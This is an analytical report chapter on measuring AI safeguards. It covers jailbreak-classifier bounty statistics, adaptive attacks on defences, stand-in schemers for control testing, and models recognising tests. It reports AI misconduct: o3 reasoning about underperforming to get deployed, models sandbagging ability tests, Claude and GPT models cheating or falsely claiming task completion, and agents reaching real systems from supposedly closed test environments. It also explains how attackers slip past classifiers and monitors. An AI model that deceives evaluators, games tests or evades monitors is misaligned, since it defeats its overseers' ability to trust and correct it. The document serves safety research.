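*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak defence that puts two classifiers around the model. One checks what the user types. The other scores the answer as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. Both are language models trained on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is and isn't allowed. For instance, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone purify a restricted chemical isn't. To cover a new kind of misuse, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples, so this part of an iteration should be quick.

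They tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find security flaws). Of the 405 people they invited, about 183 actively took part. Participants had two months to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that the model gave without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six.

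The paper's title refers to thousands of hours of red-teaming, and its abstract to over 3,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the abstract's figure is at the cautious end. They based the estimate on usage logs and calibrated it against the hours participants reported, and this calibration may have made it too high.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use. A later version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It needed 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

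These numbers describe two versions of the system. Red-teamers spent the 3,000 hours on the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with modest drawbacks had been tested only against automated attacks when the paper came out.

#### What the attackers found

The red-teamers' best results mostly came from weaknesses in the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to cover many of the points the grader checked for. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. An inner loop that replays stored attacks against the classifier alone would not have revealed that error.

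Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. But only about 16% succeeded even against a model with no safety training, probably because the red-teamers had changed the questions so much.

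#### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the defence that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had a week to get through eight questions. According to Anthropic, 339 people passed at least one, and together they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline.

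Red-teamers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours on the public version, compared with none in 4,720 hours on the prototype. This doesn't show that the public version was weaker, because if the two had been equally hard to break, a single jailbreak would have been found in the public version about 44% of the time. The tasks also differed, since one had ten questions and the other eight.

Anthropic made the challenge easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses those users found. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions, and 10% of submissions for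 one question, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of all results.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compare four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that bounty hunters found. A high-risk vulnerability is a single attack that gets at least half the unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight questions. This is a lower bar than a universal jailbreak, so the researchers have more successes to count.

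| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
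| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computing cost is for the safeguard alone, with the two-classifier system set to 100.

The paper gives no dates for the rounds, but Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* helps date them. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic closed one bounty and moved its participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4. The production system was running on a copy of live traffic by December, and the paper appeared in January. This suggests the three newer systems took about two or three months each.

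#### From two classifiers to one

Further testing of the two-classifier system revealed two kinds of attack that could beat it. In one, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. Both exploited the fact that each classifier checked only one side of the conversation.

Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues were still worried, because the gap between the two suggested that attackers could find versions that weakened the model less.

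The remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. The existing type of input classifier worked well when the team applied it to both sides of the conversation, so they didn't need a new training method. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so compute use rose by 50%.

#### Making it cheaper

The next two changes were meant mainly to save money. In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier checks every conversation and passes about 10% of them to a stronger one, which decides whether to refuse. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each one only leads to a second check. The cost fell by a factor of 5.4, of which a factor of 3 came from using a newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier.

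The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that adds up numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then averages their scores, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. The new design cut compute by another factor of eight.

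The team designed the probe by scoring different training methods on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, then had people attack the finished system. On the stored exchanges, a probe and a classifier together did better than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The saving was smaller on real traffic. If the stronger classifier has to check 5.5% of conversations, the system can't cut compute by more than a factor of about 18 compared with running that classifier on all of them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that teams that rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to them, and recommend regular human red-teaming.

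### Could the difference be luck?

The production system had 73% fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than the two-classifier system, but that figure depends on counts of 1 and 13. Together the two systems had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts, of which 198,000 (22%) were on the production system. If the two were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up there. The probability that at most one of the 14 did so is

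0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

This is a one-sided p-value, and it is above the usual 5% threshold explained in *How many test runs it takes to see an improvement*. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the exchange classifier and 0.11 for the cascade, each compared with the two-classifier system. The 95% confidence interval for the production system's vulnerability rate runs from less than 0.01 to 1.8 times the old rate.

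The last round was also too short to show much. If red-teamers had found nothing in those 198,000 attempts, the p-value would still have been 0.04. If they had made three times as many attempts and found three vulnerabilities, it would have been about 0.02. But the round already took an estimated 1,736 hours, so one three times as long would have taken more than 5,000.

The evidence looks a little stronger if the three newer systems are grouped, since all of them check the request and the answer together. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.045. This is suggestive, but the comparison was made after seeing the results.

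All these calculations assume that each vulnerability was discovered independently. The red-teamers made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many of the attempts must have been automated or small variations on earlier ones. If one person found several of the 13 vulnerabilities with related tricks, the evidence for an improvement is weaker than the p-values indicate.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the only successful attack on the production system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest on any other system. But the fastest of 13 successful attacks will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally strong. The researchers recognise that such measures depend on the amount of red-teaming, and their main measure is the rate per attempt.

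#### Cost and refusals

The compute savings are much more certain, because they don't depend on how a few attackers happened to perform. The production system uses about 1/29 as much compute as the two-classifier system and about 1/43 as much as the exchange classifier.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 23.7% is relative to the compute used to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% is relative to Claude Opus 4. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more compute to run. The relative figures in the table avoid this problem.

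Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, where it was a statistically uncertain increase in refusals. The two-classifier system in the 2026 comparison refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the production system refused about a third less than that. The last change raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, in which case the false-alarm rate is lower than the refusal rate.

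### What else changed between rounds

Even a significant difference in the counts wouldn't prove that the classifiers had improved, because the guarded model also changed. It was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one round, Claude Opus 4 in two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for the comparison between the two-classifier system and the exchange classifier, because earlier results showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't.

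Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the cascade and the production system:

- It raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower attacks.
- It stopped charging attempts against a participant's credits.
- It replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old ones and their scoring guides for practice.

These changes could have biased the results in either direction. Better rewards and practice material should help people find more vulnerabilities, which would hide some of the improvement. But free attempts could encourage people to make more careless ones, lowering the number of vulnerabilities per attempt. Smaller rewards for narrower attacks might also have led people to report fewer attacks that worked on six or seven questions.

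Comparisons between systems tested under the same bounty rules are the fairest, but they provide the weakest evidence. The p-value is 0.25 for the two-classifier system versus the exchange classifier, and about 0.5 for the cascade (5 vulnerabilities) versus the production system (1 vulnerability).

#### Attackers outside the bounty

No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the cascade to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The low vulnerability rate therefore shows how the system held up against bounty hunters, and is weaker evidence about better-equipped attackers.

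Participants in the production system's own bounty found no universal jailbreak. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported that a well-resourced automated attacker could evade the deployed classifiers on three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, with little loss of performance.

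### A 40-fold increase in expert time

UK AISI tests safeguards for several AI companies and measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its trends report compares two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes of expert time on the older model and more than 7 hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

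The two times cover somewhat different work. The experts broke the older model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. For the newer model, they had to invent an attack themselves. If they had needed to do that for the older model too, the increase might have been much smaller than 40-fold. Blocking known attacks is still an improvement, because it stops people who can only copy them.

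Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that does the testing, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. In the other examples from his talk, the time varies widely with the model and the type of request. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. Recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

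Davies thinks the progress came mainly from companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, and not from models becoming more intelligent. UK AISI's data from a public attack competition are consistent with this, showing almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This is encouraging for anyone hoping to gain from more iterations, because it suggests that progress follows effort. However, Davies also says that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress. Reusing an attack that took seven hours to invent may take only minutes.

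### Later rounds in 2026

By 2026, much of the attention had moved from biology to cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. This took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the changes worked, so the round ended without a score for the new version.

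OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report published with a model) that it searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 processor (about 80 years). UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, according to the website Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the next model, released in September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

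Anthropic had a different result with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also says that someone will probably find one eventually.

Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because of a narrower jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had reported. Anthropic's response is one of the few complete outer rounds with public dates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June,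 so the round took about 18 days. Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry because it had suspended the model for all users. It had also doubled the number of people working on these safeguards before launch.

The 99% figure covers only the technique the classifier was built to stop. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but doesn't say how many more. It argues that the original jailbreak did little harm, because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

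By September, Anthropic had reported that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, caused fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. It had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. In June, Anthropic had proposed rating a jailbreak's severity by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is for others to find. These ratings may measure the danger better than the old count of answered questions, but they can't extend the 2025 series, which covered a different kind of misuse and counted any attack that worked on at least six of eight questions.

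## When a better score does not mean more safety

A safety score can rise because the safeguard has improved, or because its developers have fitted it to the test. More runs can rule out luck, but they can't distinguish between these two explanations. Before counting a higher score as progress, researchers should check that:

- the new version also does better against attackers who have studied it;
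- the model playing the attacker attacks at least as well as a real one would;
- the models behave the same way in the test as in ordinary use;
- the test environment is really closed, so that the score covers everything the agent did.

Usefulness scores need checking too, because faulty tests can hide lost work, as *What coding problems and agent environments can score automatically* explains.

### Attackers who adapt

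When an inner loop replays stored attacks, a change can raise the score by blocking only those attacks. The single-benchmark teams in *Timing one iteration and counting its cost* had a similar problem with alignment scores.

Published defences can fail for the same reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to those original tests, which typically replayed a fixed list of old attacks or ran a general-purpose attack with little computing power.

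Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how much work it would take. A defence that takes an attacker a week to break may still be worth having, so their result doesn't show that the defences were useless. The 90% figure also doesn't apply to control, because a model working inside a company might get only a few tries and learn little from each failure. But a near-zero attack success rate on the original test was a very poor guide to how most of these defences would do against a determined attacker.

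A control team can check for this by measuring the gain twice, as in this invented example:

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks stopped | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Fresh attacks stopped | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

Here the team should count a gain of 2 points, which may be too small to distinguish from chance. The red team must attack both versions with equal effort. If it attacked only the new one, the team would compare 62% on fresh attacks with 80% on stored ones, and might conclude that the safeguard had become worse.

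Once the team has used fresh attacks to repair the safeguard, those attacks belong with the stored ones, and the next check needs new attacks.

### A simulated attacker and a real one

Researchers have no confirmed schemer to test safeguards on, so they instruct or train an ordinary model to act like one, though a real schemer might behave differently.

Supporters of control can reply that an instructed attacker is a harder test than a real schemer would be. It attacks at every opportunity, and researchers can tell it how the safeguard works. A real schemer would have to work this out for itself, and might rarely attack, because one failure could lead the developer to shut it down.

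Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) say in *The Evaluation Differential* that a test result is an upper limit on a real risk only if the test makes the harmful behaviour at least as likely as it would be in real use. They don't apply this general condition to control, but it helps show when the reply holds.

An instructed model attacks every time, so the test can't understate how often attacks happen. But the damage calculation in *Scoring safety and usefulness together* also uses the success rate from the test, so the reply holds only if the stand-in's attacks succeed at least as often as the real model's would. If 8% of the stand-in's attacks succeed and 40% of the real model's would, the true damage is five times the estimate.

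A model told to act as a schemer could be a poor substitute for a real one. It might hold back, or attack half-heartedly because its safety training conflicts with the instruction. The instruction might also leave out the kind of attack a real schemer would choose.

Another possible reason is that the tested model does not choose when to attack. Suppose a model is instructed to attack on all 100 tasks in a test and succeeds on 8. If the developer shuts it down after its first failed attack, it will succeed fewer than 0.1 times on average before then. A model that could tell in advance which 8 attacks would work could attack only on those tasks and succeed 8 times without failing. A real model is unlikely to choose that well, but attacking at every opportunity can still be an easy test for a safeguard that relies on an early failure. Researchers can check for this weakness by reporting the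 score on the tasks where attacks succeed most often, as well as the average.

#### Stand-ins made by training

Training a model to have a hidden flaw avoids the need for an instruction, but the results can depend on how the researchers trained it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their 56 models 14 hidden behaviours, and created four versions of each. They taught the behaviour either with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. (Without this second step, the models often admitted the behaviour when asked.)

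An auditing agent with the best tool identified the behaviour in more than 80% of its runs on models trained with documents. The same tool helped much less on models trained with conversations, and most of the benefit disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. The list of behaviours was the same for all the models. A team that had tested its tool only on models trained with documents would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

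Ryan Greenblatt, a control researcher, raises a related worry in the comments under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Current models generally can't hide secret aims reliably, so testers can often expose them just by putting them in many situations and watching what they do. He doesn't expect this to work on the systems that worry him most. A tool could therefore look good for years because the models it was tested on were bad at hiding their aims.

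Safeguards meant to detect deception itself are even harder to test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing them requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which researchers don't yet have. Control researchers can label attacks when they have told the model to attack. But a detector trained on those labels might learn to recognise a model following an instruction to attack, and then miss one that is deceiving people for its own reasons. A monitor that looks for the security hole in the finished code depends less on why the model attacked.

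### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model raised the possibility, in its written reasoning, of doing badly on purpose to get deployed. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

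When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on the control score depends on what the test measures. If researchers want to know how often a model misbehaves without being told to, one that behaves well because it recognises the test will look safer than it is. Recognition matters less when researchers have told the model to attack, because it already has a reason to attack, but it still matters if the model deliberately attacks badly.

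#### How common recognition is

Vishwarupe and colleagues review evidence from several AI companies. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs that they recognised a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of problems in a destructive coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a separate alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it might be in a test in only about 9% of transcripts. The figures come from different tests and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that researchers who only read what a model writes will miss many cases where it recognises a test.

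Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning.

Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, compares cases where a model's reasoning showed suspicion of a test with cases where it didn't. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the suspicious cases and 39% of the others, and two other open models also acted unsafely less often when suspicious. But suspicion didn't appear to change outcomes systematically. In one case, the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, but the model then carried out the dangerous instruction. The gap might also arise because some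 tasks both look more suspicious and are easier to handle safely.

#### Why more runs don't help

A larger sample doesn't remove an error that affects every run, and adding realistic cases doesn't help if researchers publish only the average. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove the point about averages with two imaginary models. One shows a certain behaviour in every test-like case and never in ordinary use, while the other shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of each kind of case, both average 50%.

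Researchers therefore need to score the two kinds of case separately, with the same tasks and scoring rule. The correction can be large. In an example from the same paper, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests that the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, the corrected estimate is 25%, well above the limit.

It isn't clear how easily researchers can build tests that models don't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models were barely better than chance at telling the institute's real coding sessions from ordinary tasks run through its test software. But when asked, two Claude models could distinguish real use from tests that gave them a chance to sabotage research. This is a problem for control research because a control setting must also contain an opportunity for harm.

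Sometimes it is best not to draw a conclusion from a test result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo decided the results couldn't be reliable evidence of alignment.

A developer might instead argue that its model can't recognise and exploit its situation. Google DeepMind made such an argument, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the tests behind it. The results moderately supported the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the broader claim that the models lack the awareness that would matter in deployment. For example, most of the tests took place within one session, so they couldn't show what a model might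 work out over several.

### Settings that aren't closed

Test attacks are harmless only if the setting is closed. In 2026, agents that AI companies were evaluating in supposedly closed environments reached other organisations' real computer systems. Researchers therefore have to test a setting's isolation before they rely on its scores. They also need to record every outside connection, because a scorer that checks only files inside the setting would count a run as harmless even if the agent had done damage elsewhere.

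Stricter isolation has drawbacks. An agent without internet access can't do some of the work that companies want from it, so the usefulness score covers fewer kinds of task. The environment may also look more artificial, which could make it easier for the agent to recognise the test. Researchers can imitate outside services inside the environment, but building convincing imitations takes time.

### Should researchers try to make the numbers go up?

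These problems are part of a wider dispute about whether a shared metric helps or misleads a young field. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks proposes measuring how much more often an auditing agent finds known hidden problems in models when it has a new tool than when it doesn't.

One of his examples is research on tools that describe how two models differ. Now, a researcher might apply such a tool to a few models and judge whether the differences it lists look real. Under the proposal, the researcher would give the tool to the agent and see whether the agent's success rate rose. Teams would all use the same test and could find out whether a project was working before publishing it.

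Marks cautions that the field needs many more test models and that the tests will have to change as AI systems do. He would find it "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from models with artificial flaws, because researchers might develop methods that work only on those. He suggests also testing whether agents can find problems that arose by accident in released models, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. An early one took an estimated 8 to 12 person-months, though Marks thought he could build a similar one in 1.5 to 3.

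#### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, the post's main critic, argues that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. He wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else, "not to optimize on proxies that someone else has designed". He expects the nature of the problem to make those proxies bad. He says that if physicists after Galileo had chosen a number to improve, they would have had no idea which number would lead to the later discoveries.

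Ngo also argues that research without a shared metric still gets plenty of feedback, because scientists constantly learn from whether their theories predict what happens, whatever their colleagues think of the work. He would rather have junior researchers disagree about what to pursue than agree on a metric too early.

Marks replies that he also thinks bad metrics are worse than none. He asks for objections to the specific metric he is defending, which he reached after long thought and several technical advances.

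Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, expects most auditing methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given test model, so he cares less about raising a success rate from 50% to 60% than about finding a method that obviously helps a lot. He thinks building good test models is the hard and valuable part. Marks agrees that this is the hardest part, but says that researchers need auditing agents to make the tests repeatable, because a human auditor who has found the answer can't take the same test again.

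#### What the later benchmark adds

The benchmark from Sheshadri and colleagues, which Marks co-authored, provides some evidence for both sides. In his original post, Marks reported that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, were among the most helpful to auditing agents. He thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that such tools were becoming useful for alignment, but the result came from a narrow set of test models. On the benchmark's 56 new models, an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which all had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to between 52% and 58%. Interpretability tools helped on some kinds of model but did worse than these three overall. The auditing agents also differed between the two studies, so the new results don't clearly overturn the earlier one.

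Ngo could point out that a researcher who trusted the first number might have spent months on the wrong tools. But a broader measurement was needed to reveal the problem. The new benchmark also showed that some tools produced accurate clues on their own but didn't help the agent, which either ignored the clues or failed to interpret them. Researchers would probably have missed this by judging the tools only on their output.

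Marks therefore has the better case on comparing tools, as long as the test models are varied and researchers keep replacing them. Ngo's objection is stronger when researchers are deciding which dangers to study. They can't tell from a higher success rate on 14 implanted behaviours whether a future model's flaws will resemble any of them. To judge that, they need some understanding of misalignment.

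Ngo's objection also allows some use of metrics in control. He says that working towards a known metric is engineering, and that some people should be doing it in a field like cybersecurity. Much of control research is similar. He adds that engineers won't get far without a firm scientific foundation.

### Errors that iteration may not correct

Even many iterations may not expose a bad proxy. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan to have AI agents do more and more of alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

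Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some tasks without a clear criterion are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. It is harder to decide what an experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable one, and experts may all make the same mistake, in which case consulting more of them won't help.

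One such task is judging how much a proxy reveals about a model's real behaviour. Another is combining pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumptions. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and ten studies each double those odds. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if they all depend on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being wrong, and are worthless if it is, the chance is about 5%. Ten control experiments that use the same kind of instructed attacker could have this problem, even in ten different settings.

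In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists later gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this process, because the test that exposes a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model.

The paper predicts that automation will make the errors harder to find. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. And if agents design the metrics as well, a flaw in a metric will affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it. The paper cites current warning signs. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5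 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

This argument describes what could go wrong, but the paper doesn't estimate how often it would. The paper also acknowledges that many of the errors current models make are fairly easy to catch. Control research is less exposed to this risk because its results are easier to score, but automating the inner loop won't make it easier to judge whether the attackers, tasks and surroundings are realistic enough.

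Researchers may be able to measure some of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest telling an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and counting how many a review team finds with help from other agents. This would show which review methods catch the most planted mistakes, though reviewers might do better or worse on mistakes that nobody planted.

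## Comparing the gain per iteration in the two fields

How quickly a field improves its safeguards depends on how long each iteration takes and how much improvement it brings. The gain per iteration is the change in one score, with the other held fixed, between successive versions of a safeguard tested in the same setting against an equally strong attacker. Anthropic has published enough about its jailbreak classifiers for a rough calculation of this gain, but the reviews and official agendas on control research don't contain the numbers needed for a similar one.

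### How to calculate it

If two versions are equally useful, the gain in safety is

gain = old failure rate ÷ new failure rate

A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both twofold gains, because each halves the number of attacks that get through. The safety score rises by ten points in one case and by one point in the other, so comparing points would make late progress look trivial. Over k changes, the average gain per change is

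average gain = (first failure rate ÷ last failure rate)^(1/k)

Three twofold gains multiply to an eightfold gain, and the cube root of eight is two. The same formulas work for compute cost or false alarms if the failure rate stays the same.

Without the condition about the other score, a team could claim a gain by making its monitor stricter. Scoring both together also prevents this. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, describes NESSiE, a benchmark that pairs a task where the model must withhold information with one where it must provide it. The model gets credit only if it does both, so a model that always refuses gets none. A model that gets 80% of each kind right could pass anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs. But a control team would still need the separate scores to know what a change had improved.

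The two failure rates have to meet the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for a fair comparison, so a reader needs to know the attacker, the tasks, the rule for success and the number of tries. The calculation also requires these records for each version:

- how many attacks the attacker made and how many got through, and what counts as one attack;
- how long the attacker spent;
- the usefulness score, the false-alarm rate and the computing cost;
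- how long the iteration took.

Teams should also report the versions that failed, since a series made up only of successes will exaggerate the typical gain.

The unit used to report a failure rate matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a rate that is low per tool call can be high per task when a task takes hundreds of calls.

### The calculation for jailbreak defence

The figures from Cunningham and colleagues for four successive systems give three changes:

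| Change | Computing cost fell by a factor of | Vulnerability rate fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers to exchange classifier | 0.67 (it rose by half) | 2.1 |
| Exchange classifier to two-stage cascade | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Two-stage cascade to production system | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| All three changes | 29 | 3.7 |
| Average per change | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Cost fell threefold per change on average, but it rose at the first change, an increase the team accepted to close a weakness. Without the threefold saving from the newer classifier model, cost would have fallen about 9.5-fold in total, or 2.1-fold per change.

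The 1.5-fold average for the vulnerability rate is much less certain, because red-teamers found only 13 vulnerabilities in the first system and one in the last. Taking the cube root of the 95% confidence interval for the whole series gives an interval for the average effect of each change, from a rise in the rate of about a fifth to a more than fivefold fall.

The small counts also make it hard to say that safety stayed fixed while the cascade cut compute 5.4-fold. The exchange classifier and the cascade had almost identical vulnerability rates, but those rates are based on only two and five vulnerabilities. The cascade's true rate could be anywhere from one-sixth to ten times the exchange classifier's.

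Usefulness was held only partly constant. The team set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It set the threshold of the cascade's stronger classifier the same way, but tested that classifier alone. On real traffic, the four systems' refusal rates ranged from 0.036% to 0.073%. The guarded model, the bounty rules and half the questions also changed during the series, so the attackers may not have been equally strong throughout.

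The exchange classifier looks like the strongest of the four systems when judged by the hours needed to find successful attacks. Red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got the two-classifier system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The cascade's five high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, and the production system's only one took 30. These averages come from a handful of attacks of differing severity, so they aren't enough to overturn the ranking by vulnerability rate, but they show how much the gain depends on the choice of score.

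Each of the three changes also combines many smaller ones that the team tried between rounds. The averages are therefore gains per outer iteration, which takes two or three months, and aren't comparable to the gain from one pass through an inner loop.

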